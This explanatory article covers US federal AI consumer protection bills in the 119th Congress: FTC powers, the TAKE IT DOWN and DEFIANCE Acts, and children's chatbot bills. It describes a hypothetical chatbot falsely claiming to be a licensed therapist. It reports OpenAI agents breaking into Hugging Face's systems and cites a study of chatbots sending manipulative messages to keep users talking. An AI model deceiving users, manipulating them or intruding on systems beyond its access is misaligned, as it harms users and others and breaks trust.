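# Federal AI consumer protection bills in the United States: how they work and how they have fared in Congress

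## Existing consumer law and the path a bill must take

Federal AI consumer protection bills aim to protect people from harm by artificial intelligence (AI). They cover people who use AI products, people whom others target with those products, and people whom software makes decisions about. Members of Congress introduced dozens of these bills in the 119th Congress, which sits from January 2025 to January 2027. By August 2026, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 had become law. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images, real or fabricated, posted without the consent of the person in them.

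Most of the harms that AI consumer protection bills address are familiar ones in a new form. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a filing by a Washington research and advocacy group, lists fraud, economic loss, employment discrimination, harassment, impersonation and extortion among them. Separate bills address catastrophic risks, the possibility that the most advanced models could cause or enable large-scale disasters. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of pending bills.

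No federal statute regulates AI broadly. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had been enacted by May 2025, and none created broad regulatory powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Opponents of new rules argue that agencies can apply existing law to AI and that early regulation would burden small companies most. Supporters answer that clear rules would protect people from unsafe or discriminatory systems and spare developers legal uncertainty. The strength of both arguments depends a good deal on what existing law already covers.

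### What federal law already covers

The broadest consumer statute is the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 of the act forbids most businesses to engage in unfair or deceptive practices, whatever technology they use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 but has no authority over banks, airlines or telephone carriers, which other agencies regulate.

A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC does not have to show that the claim fooled any particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the agency.

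Unfairness is a separate test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A company can therefore act unfairly without saying anything false, which makes unfairness the natural charge against a dangerous product, though the FTC has more to prove.

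The penalties are weaker than the prohibitions. A company that violates section 5 for the first time usually faces no fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties, which now exceed $50,000 per violation, mainly in four situations:

- the company has broken an earlier FTC order against it;
- it has knowingly broken a specific FTC rule;
- it has violated another statute to which Congress attached penalties;
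- it knew that the FTC had already ruled the same conduct unlawful in a contested case.

Refunds have also become harder to obtain. For forty years the FTC relied on section 13(b) of the Act to recover most of the money it returned to fraud victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b) does not let the agency recover money for section 5 violations. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), submitted to the Senate in April, agrees with that reading and repeats an earlier statement that Congress could fix the problem by legislation. The FTC can still seek refunds in court, though more slowly, where a company has broken a rule, or where the agency has first won an administrative order and can then show that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

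Recent AI cases reflect these limits. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an order that forbids Workado to make false or unsupported claims. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and allegedly overstated its accuracy. The judgments against Air AI and FBA Machine were for $18 million and $15.7 million, although the FTC suspended part of the second because the defendants could not pay. Both companies sold business opportunities, which a specific FTC rule covers. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement. One media company agreed to pay $880,000 after being accused of making up an "Active Listening" advertising service that supposedly eavesdropped through people's devices.

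Other statutes govern particular decisions, whether a person or a program makes them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits, and it entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for their rejection. A lender cannot meet that duty by citing only a model's output. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in home sales, rentals and mortgages. In health care, the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews some diagnostic software as a medical device. Federal health privacy rules apply to hospitals and insurers but generally not to a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public.

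These statutes leave gaps even where they apply. If an insurer's software wrongly rejects claims from all patients alike, the insurer may have broken its contracts or state insurance law, but federal civil rights statutes offer patients little help because the insurer has not discriminated.

### A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist

Suppose a company charges a monthly fee for a companion chatbot, which is designed to simulate friendship or emotional support. A user in distress asks whether the chatbot is qualified to help. It falsely replies that it is a licensed therapist and gives a made-up license number.

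The claim easily meets two parts of the deception test. It is false, and it is material because a professional license gives customers a reason to trust the advice and keep paying for it. Whether it would mislead a reasonable customer is more open to argument. The company might say that everyone knows software cannot hold a license, but the FTC judges claims about a product aimed at a particular group from the standpoint of a reasonable member of that group. People who seek emotional support late at night may be easier to mislead than the general public. A disclaimer deep in the terms of service would not help the company much.

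The harder problem is attributing the false claim to the company. The claim is plainly the company's own if its advertisements promised a licensed therapist, but if the words appeared only in the chatbot's output, the company may argue that it never made or intended them. It might cite the case of Rytr, a writing service whose customers could use it to produce fake product reviews. The FTC obtained an order against Rytr in 2024 but set it aside in December 2025. As DiResta recounts, the agency concluded that the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would. Rytr is a weak defense here, though courts need not agree, because the therapist chatbot misleads the company's own customer, with no dishonest user in between.

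To prove an unfairness claim, the FTC would need evidence of substantial harm, such as a user giving up real treatment, and would have to show that users could not reasonably have protected themselves.

If the FTC wins a case over a first violation, it can obtain an order forbidding the claim, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. The user gets nothing directly. Section 5 contains no private right of action, which would let injured people sue under the statute themselves. State law may fill part of the gap, because many state consumer statutes let people sue and state licensing boards can pursue unlicensed practice. Federal law would still not have required the company to test the chatbot for such claims before selling it. Most of the pending bills try to add duties of this kind in advance, or a remedy afterwards.

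### The FTC's position in 2026

How far the FTC uses these powers depends on its leadership as well as the statute. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators on April 15, 2026 that the agency would act against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that AI makes easier, but that it should not be an overarching regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). His position fits the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review past investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. The reversal in Rytr followed five months later.

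On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a more contentious use of section 5. After a 2–0 vote of its commissioners, it published a draft policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). An executive order had directed the FTC to explain how section 5 applies when developers alter a model's outputs in response to state law, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

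The agency's draft, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), argues that customers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at accuracy because companies market them as tools that give the best answer they can. A company that secretly steers the outputs toward some other goal may therefore deceive its customers. The statement applies this reasoning even to companies trying to comply with a state law, and it cites Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. A company may avoid the problem by telling customers what its model is designed to do, provided that the disclosure is prominent enough to change what they expect.

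The draft also bears on the therapist example. According to DiResta, the FTC accepts that a wrong answer does not by itself violate section 5. A company violates it by misstating how often errors occur, or by making a design choice that puts another goal ahead of what users reasonably expect. A chatbot that accidentally invents a license once might therefore not violate section 5, but designing it to pose as a therapist would.

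EPIC asked the FTC to rescind the statement. It argued first that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state consumer law, and is more likely to commit a violation by flouting one. Second, it argued that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, or displace it with federal law, through a policy statement, because only Congress can do that by legislating. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

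EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot cancel a state law, because it announces how an agency reads its statute and courts can disagree. The draft does not quite claim to cancel state law, since a company could obey Colorado's law and satisfy the FTC by disclosing what it has done. EPIC has a stronger practical concern that a company afraid of a federal lawsuit has a reason to do less than state law requires. Whether Congress should override state AI laws is a separate and larger dispute. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no step after the comment period closed on July 31.

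By autumn the FTC had taken a harder tone toward AI developers. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ferguson said on September 25 that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and that it was too early for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports both remarks in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, as well as an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers both the handling of consumer data and controls on agents, so consumer harm and the wider risks of advanced models are not always separate in practice.

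Many of the pending bills would give the FTC new duties, but the agency's chairman wants to try its existing powers first.

### From introduction to signature

A bill begins when a member introduces it in the House of Representatives, where its number starts with "H.R.", or in the Senate, where it starts with "S." Sponsors often arrange for a companion bill with the same or similar text in the other chamber. The chamber then refers the bill to a committee, and most bills never advance further.

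Bills that advance go to markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Three committees matter most for AI consumer protection. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the FTC, so bills that rely on that agency tend to go there. The Senate Judiciary Committee handles crimes and lawsuits, so bills with criminal penalties tend to go to it. A sponsor's choice of enforcement can therefore decide which committee gets the bill. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee covers consumer protection and much of health care.

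The GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots and children, shows the early steps. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it on October 28, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. The committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, as his office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The approved version replaced the bill's entire text, a common change that Congress calls an amendment in the nature of a substitute. On May 11 the committee formally reported the bill and the Senate placed it on its calendar, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* page. A place on the calendar makes a bill eligible for a vote but does not schedule one.

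The Senate has two main ways to pass a bill. The faster is unanimous consent, under which a bill passes if no senator objects. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill for victims of sexual deepfakes, passed this way in January 2026. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) links its speed to public anger over sexual images that people had generated with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. If any senator objects, the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, after which a simple majority can pass the bill. Neither party has 60 seats in the 119th Congress, so a contested bill needs support from both, as well as days of floor time.

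The House can pass a bill by a simple majority under its ordinary procedure, with no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. A faster procedure for less disputed measures requires a two-thirds majority.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. On June 29, 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the vote and senators' objections to the package. *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (Roll Call, 2026) identified a competing Senate measure as the obstacle. Five weeks after the House vote, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved that measure, the Kids Online Safety Act. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) noted that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. They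 can do so in a joint conference committee or by sending amendments back and forth, but each chamber must vote again on any text it has not already passed.

The last step is the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, two thirds of each chamber can override the veto.

A proposal can also become law as part of a must-pass bill, meaning one that Congress is expected to enact. Examples are annual spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. Members try to attach other measures to these bills because voting against the attachment then means voting against the whole bill. By the Congressional Research Service's count, nearly half of the AI measures enacted by May 2025 were provisions in spending or defense bills. But those provisions dealt largely with research and the government's own use of AI, which arouse less opposition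 than duties on private companies.

Whichever of these routes a bill takes, it lapses if Congress has not enacted it by January 2027, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. That left the lame-duck session, the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress.

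### Where the leading bills stand

Most of the entries below rely on Steptoe's tracker, last updated on August 3, 2026. The tracker lists the GUARD Act as only introduced, but the official version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), is labeled "Reported in Senate" and dated May 11.

The tracker also predates the August 5 Senate Commerce markup, where the committee advanced four child-safety proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. One part of that package would create "family accounts" through which parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). That provision matches Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which is distinct from a House bill with the same short name.

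Every bill in the table that has moved past introduction concerns sexual images or children. "Introduced" means the tracker showed no further progress on August 3.

| Type of safeguard | Bill | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of sexual deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 146) | Became law, May 19, 2025 |
| Compensation for victims of sexual deepfakes | DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) | Passed Senate, January 13, 2026 |
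| Children's online safety, including chatbots | KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Passed House, June 29, 2026 |
| Children's online safety | Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1748) | Approved by Senate Commerce, August 5, 2026 |
| Limits on children's chatbots | GUARD Act (S. 3062) | On Senate calendar, May 11, 2026 |
| Limits on children's chatbots | CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Approved by Senate Commerce, August 5, 2026 |
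| Disclosure of AI content and chatbots | AI Labeling Act (S. 4915) | Introduced |
| Penalties for AI scams | AI Fraud Accountability Act (H.R. 7786 / S. 3982) | Introduced |
| Platform duties against scam advertisements | SCAM Act (H.R. 7548 / S. 3774) | Introduced |
| Pricing | Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act (H.R. 4640) | Introduced |
| Health insurance | Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act (H.R. 9734) | Introduced |
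| Impact assessments and audits | AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356 / S. 3308) | Introduced |
| Right to sue AI companies | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Introduced |

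## Removing sexual deepfakes and compensating their victims

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent. As a consumer protection measure, it also requires online platforms to remove those images when the person in them asks. The Act covers both private photographs that former partners post out of revenge and sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people that anyone can now make with AI. It does not let victims sue. The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of deepfakes that right, but it has been pending in the House since January 2026.

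### Which images the law covers

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), as enacted, applies to "intimate visual depictions" of an identifiable person. It takes that term from a 2022 statute, whose definition includes exposed genitals and sexually explicit conduct. A person is identifiable if their face, likeness or another recognizable feature, such as a distinctive birthmark, appears with the image.

A fake counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, could not tell it from a real image. The crime therefore does not cover an obvious cartoon. It usually does not cover a realistic fake of someone in a bikini either, because the image shows nothing included in the 2022 definition.

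Publishing a covered image of an adult is a crime only if the publisher acts knowingly and either intends or causes harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm. It is not a crime if the image shows something the person willingly exposed in public or commercially, or if the image is a matter of public concern. If the image is a forgery, prosecutors must also show that the person did not consent to its publication. If it is real, they must also show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy. Agreeing to pose for a picture does not count as consent to its publication.

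For images of minors, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime if the aim is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Person in the image | Publishing it | Threatening to publish a real image | Threatening to publish a forgery |
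|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 years | 2 years | 18 months |
| Minor | 3 years | 3 years | 30 months |

A court must also order a convicted publisher to pay the victim restitution. The Act gives victims no other way to get money, so compensation depends on a prosecutor bringing the case and winning it.

Someone who makes a forgery and keeps it private commits no offense under the Act. Sharing it with one other person may not be an offense either, because the Act does not define "publish." A court might decide that the word does not cover an email or direct message to a single recipient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). At least one federal court has read publishing to include Twitter direct messages, but under a different section of communications law. The definition matters in schools, where students may pass a fake image from phone to phone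 without posting it.

### One notice, from filing to removal or refusal

Suppose a student finds a fake nude image of herself on a public discussion forum. A classmate made it from a vacation photo. The forum is a "covered platform" because it serves the public and mainly hosts what its users post. The Act excludes broadband providers, email and sites that mainly offer material they have selected themselves, such as a streaming service. That last exclusion does not cover sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business.

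The student, or someone she authorizes, sends the forum a written notice. It must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the forum to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, with any relevant details;
- her contact information, or that of the person acting for her.

She does not need a police report or a court order, and she does not have to show that the image harmed her.

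Once the forum receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of. A cropped or edited version is not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately. She must also notify every other site that carries the image. The forum has no duty to look for such images before someone complains.

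The forum may refuse, for example on the grounds that the notice does not include the image's location or that nobody could recognize her in it. The Act gives her no way to appeal. If the forum neither removes the image nor replies within 48 hours, she can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency then decides whether to pursue the matter.

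If the FTC does act, it has more power than in an ordinary case under section 5 of the FTC Act. Congress treated a platform's failure to "reasonably comply" as a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek a fine for a first offense. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC can also pursue nonprofit platforms, which are usually outside its jurisdiction.

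The forum's lawyers could still question whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act names both intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries, while the removal part names only intimate visual depictions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress may have excluded forgeries from the removal duty by not naming them, or the term "intimate visual depiction" may already include them, since the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The second reading looks stronger, because the first would defeat much of the law's purpose and ignore that definition.

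A platform could also invoke Section 230, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The Act does not expressly address how its removal duty fits with that protection.

### How the bill became law

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, presented the bill at a news conference in June 2024. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was the other lead sponsor in the Senate, and Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, led the House version. One of the best-known campaigners was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make and circulate fake nude images of her. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a page by RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence, makes the wider case for the law by describing platforms that refused to act and laws that did not account for AI-generated images.

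First Lady Melania Trump also championed the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28. President Trump signed it on May 19. More than 100 organizations had endorsed it, including Microsoft and the National Association of Counties, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General.

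The bill's content helps explain the lopsided vote. Its criminal penalties fall on people whom few politicians would defend, and every state already had some law against nonconsensual intimate images. Platforms got a year to prepare, have to act only after someone complains, and are protected from lawsuits over good-faith removals. Companies that build image generators have no new duties unless they also run a covered platform. The bill also did not override state law, which avoided the dispute that has divided Congress over other AI bills. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a hostile legal analysis on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the technology industry's "overwhelming (and shortsighted)" support.

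Leaving out a private right of action probably made the bill easier for platforms to accept. The omission may not have been essential to the vote, since the Senate later passed the DEFIANCE Act without objection, but that bill mainly targets people who make and spread deepfakes.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The platform duties took effect on May 19, 2026. Shortly before then, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to major platforms, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit and Snapchat. The FTC (2026) also published guidance for victims and businesses.

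The agency then warned twelve "nudify" websites, whose tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The letters urged the companies to "immediately come into compliance," according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC did not name the sites and threatened fines if they refused to comply, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

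Those warnings concern nudify tools, which produce only fakes, so the FTC evidently believes that the removal duty covers forgeries. It also seems willing to treat a site that generates images as a covered platform, even though the Act's main definition describes a forum for users' posts. The FTC may be relying on a further category in the Act, which covers sites that regularly make nonconsensual intimate images available. A court could disagree with the FTC on either point.

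Warning letters impose no penalty. Courts probably won't settle the open questions about the Act until a platform contests a fine. In September the FTC was still urging victims to report platforms that ignored them.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions have applied since May 2025, but prosecutors can often charge the same conduct under other laws. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people accused of using the chatbot Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Some of the arrests followed reports from X, the social network where Grok operates. The Act's publication crimes exclude images that already count as child pornography, because older statutes cover them. Counting only prosecutions under the Act would therefore understate how often people face charges over sexual deepfakes.

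Evidence on removals is thin, partly because the Act does not require platforms to report how many notices they receive, grant or refuse. Some figures come from one celebrity, Hilton (2026), who wrote in *Taking down my deepfakes isn’t enough* that a company called Loti had helped her identify more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of herself, of which more than 74,000, or about 70%, had been removed.

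The figures do not isolate the Act's effect, because they do not show how many removals followed a notice under the law, how long those removals took, or how many images came down before May 2026. Hilton is also Loti's chief advocacy officer, and few victims can pay a company to search the internet for them. Even so, the figures illustrate the weakness of a system that starts with a complaint, since a victim has to find each image before anyone must remove it.

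### False notices and excessive removal

Critics fear that people will use the removal process against lawful material. Goldman's blog points out that the process may cover more content than the crime does. The criminal provisions exempt matters of public concern, images that people willingly exposed in public, and disclosures for medical or legal purposes, but the removal provisions list no such exemptions. A politician could send a notice about a newsworthy photograph, or a performer could demand the removal of a film scene made with consent.

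The Act gives platforms an incentive to remove images, because wrongly keeping one up risks a fine of $53,088, while a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from lawsuits. That protection applies only if the circumstances make it apparent that the image was published unlawfully, but a busy moderator with 48 hours to decide may not examine them closely. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest the removal and sets no specific penalty for a false notice.

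Some critics also worry that the bill could be used for political ends. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, President Trump said he would use it himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. The remark may have been a joke, but the FTC's leaders now answer to the White House, and the agency chooses which platforms to pursue.

Supporters have answered mainly in constitutional terms. ARI's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the bill served a compelling government interest and was narrowly tailored to it, and that the images have "little, if any, expressive value" under the First Amendment. The Act also offers some safeguards. A notice must include a signature and a statement of good faith, and a platform has to comply only "reasonably," which leaves room to reject a plainly false notice.

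ARI's argument is stronger for the crime than for the removal process. A prosecutor must prove to a jury that an image meets the definition, but a platform must act before anyone has established whether it does. The case for fast removal is strong because copies spread within hours and a victim cannot undo that later, but it does not explain why a poster has no way to object afterward. Congress could add a right to object without slowing removals in the first 48 hours, although it would need to keep victims' contact details from their harassers. How often wrongful removals happen is unknown, and platforms have no duty to publish the figures that would show this.

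### What the DEFIANCE Act would add

A 2022 federal law lets people sue over some intimate images, but it does not explicitly mention fakes, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the law covers them. The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of fakes a clear right to sue.

The bill covers earlier conduct than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. It would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, even if that person never published it. The victim could also sue anyone who shared it, who asked for it and received it, or who kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that there was no consent or recklessly ignored that possibility, and labeling the image as fake is no defense. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks the bill and members' positions on it, sets out these terms.

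A victim who wins in court could choose either a fixed sum or compensation for actual losses plus any profit the defendant made. The fixed sum would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. This option matters because it is hard to put a dollar value on humiliation. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to delete the images. Victims could sue under a pseudonym. They would have ten years to sue after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later.

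The student in the earlier example could therefore sue her classmate without waiting for a prosecutor or the FTC. But she might not collect anything, because a teenager is unlikely to have $150,000. Other victims may also struggle to collect, because many people who post deepfakes use anonymous accounts and some live abroad. The bill might do more to deter people with money and a reputation to lose, or people who sell deepfakes as a business, than to compensate the typical victim.

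The bill has drawn support from groups that often criticize internet regulation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, endorsed the earlier version in 2024 because it expected the bill to have little effect on valuable speech. OpenAI was the first AI company to endorse the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement of DEFIANCE Act*. OpenAI gave up little by doing so, since the bill chiefly targets users who make and spread deepfakes.

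Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, raised the main recorded objection in June 2024. She argued that the earlier version was so broad that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a large number of lawsuits. The requirement that a defendant act knowingly should protect most of them, though a platform that ignored repeated complaints might have less protection. The Senate has since passed the bill twice without a dissenting vote.

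The second of those votes, on January 13, 2026, came amid anger over Grok, a chatbot that people had used around the turn of the year to alter photographs of others, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. Techdirt reports that Elon Musk joined in by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini. However, a bill on sexually explicit images may not cover many of the bikini pictures.

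### Why the House has not voted

Nine days after the Senate vote, the bill's House sponsors, Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Republican Laurel Lee of Florida, appeared at the Capitol with Hilton and other survivors. *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates*, from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, credits one of them, Francesca Mani, with campaigning for young victims. The sponsors reported progress in their talks with House leaders. According to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Hilton returned on November 17 to make the same request, and the House had still not taken up the bill. On December 2, Semblen still listed it as held at the House desk, meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee.

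The most likely explanation is political. Politico, citing four people working on the legislation, reported in July that Republican leaders did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign in 2028. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed the report. TheWrap's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* quotes Ocasio-Cortez as saying that others told her staff a bill could not move because it had her name on it.

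These sources want the bill to pass, so they have a reason to blame its opponents' motives, but Republican leaders have offered no other explanation. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill "very important" but acknowledged that the committee had no plans to act on it. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported it but was unsure of its status in committee, according to Wheeler's report in the conservative Daily Wire, *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*. Lee expressed "growing concern" about the delay and said politics should not prevent a vote.

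The DEFIANCE Act had nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties in July. Semblen lists no member of Congress as opposed, though it has found clear public positions for only eight. The contrast with the TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests that agreement on a bill's content is not enough for it to become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a Republican lead sponsor in each chamber and the first lady's support, while the DEFIANCE Act's best-known champion is a Democrat whom Republicans expect to run against them.

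Democrats will control the House from January, which should remove this obstacle. But if the bill has lapsed by then, the Senate would have to pass it again, and its lead sponsor there, Dick Durbin of Illinois, is retiring.

### Unwanted images and copied voices

The CONSENT Act would instead let people sue when they receive an intimate image without having agreed to it, whether the image is real or made with AI. Representative Jennifer McClellan and Senator Brian Schatz, both Democrats, introduced it in 2026. Steptoe had recorded no further progress by August 3.

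The NO FAKES Act is much broader because it also covers nonsexual fakes. It would give every individual the right to authorize or refuse digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance. A singer could act against a song that copies their voice, and an ordinary person could act against a video that fakes their endorsement. Anyone who used a replica in certain ways without authorization would be liable, though the bill exempts some uses, such as education and genuine news coverage. Separate bills address fraud with cloned voices.

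The NO FAKES Act also has a notice-and-removal system, with two protections that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. The person who posted the material could send a counter-notice to dispute its removal, and both sides would face penalties for false or deceptive claims. These protections are more necessary in the NO FAKES Act because people may have good reason to imitate a real person in a political parody or documentary.

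Salazar and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, lead the 2026 version, and its other sponsors include Representative Madeleine Dean and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn argues that people "deserve meaningful protections" against impersonation, whether they are artists or students. The RIAA, the recording industry's trade association, endorses the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Salazar's *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2026). YouTube, which would have to process many of the notices, backed the 2025 version. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it, arguing that it would push platforms to filter uploads and remove lawful parody and criticism. Counter-notices would address only part of that objection, because many people will not risk a legal dispute to get such material restored.

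Another source of conflict is that the bill would preempt state laws on digital replicas, except for rights to sue that already existed on January 2, 2025. States could not freely add new protections as the technology changed.

The bill had made less formal progress than the DEFIANCE Act, although the announcement from Salazar's office includes a description of it as the "most advanced piece of AI legislation before Congress." On August 3, Steptoe still listed the bill as introduced, nearly seven months after the Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act.

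## Limits on chatbots used by children

The bills on children's chatbots address risks from the product itself, especially companion chatbots, while the deepfake bills address people who use AI against someone else. Three chatbot bills have advanced in Congress, and they differ mainly over who decides whether a child may use one. The GUARD Act would bar anyone under 18 from using companion chatbots. The CHATBOT Act would leave the decision to parents. The SAFE BOTs Act, which the House has passed as part of the KIDS Act, would let children use chatbots but require companies to give warnings and adopt some safeguards.

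### The evidence of harm

On September 16, 2025, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide in 2025. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Other families have since come forward. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

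These cases give Congress good reason to examine the products, but they cannot show how common such harm is or how much a chatbot contributed to any one death. Research does not settle those questions either. Much of the evidence on how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026).

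In a 2025 survey, 12% of teens said they had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, though this figure may include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A week-long study found that companions temporarily eased loneliness each time people used them, with the largest effect on the first day. But other research describes a cycle in which lonely people spend more time with the technology and become lonelier. Both could be true, since companions might relieve loneliness for an evening but leave someone with fewer friends a year later.

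The evidence is firmer on one design choice, the use of manipulative messages to keep people talking after they say goodbye. A 2025 study found that several chatbots sent such messages, and that users who received them stayed longer than users who received an ordinary farewell. The study did not show an effect on anyone's health. Researchers have also linked long conversations to delusions, withdrawal from other people and greater susceptibility to suicide, but the Congressional Research Service says the long-term effects are not yet well understood. It suggests that Congress could fund studies lasting more than a year.

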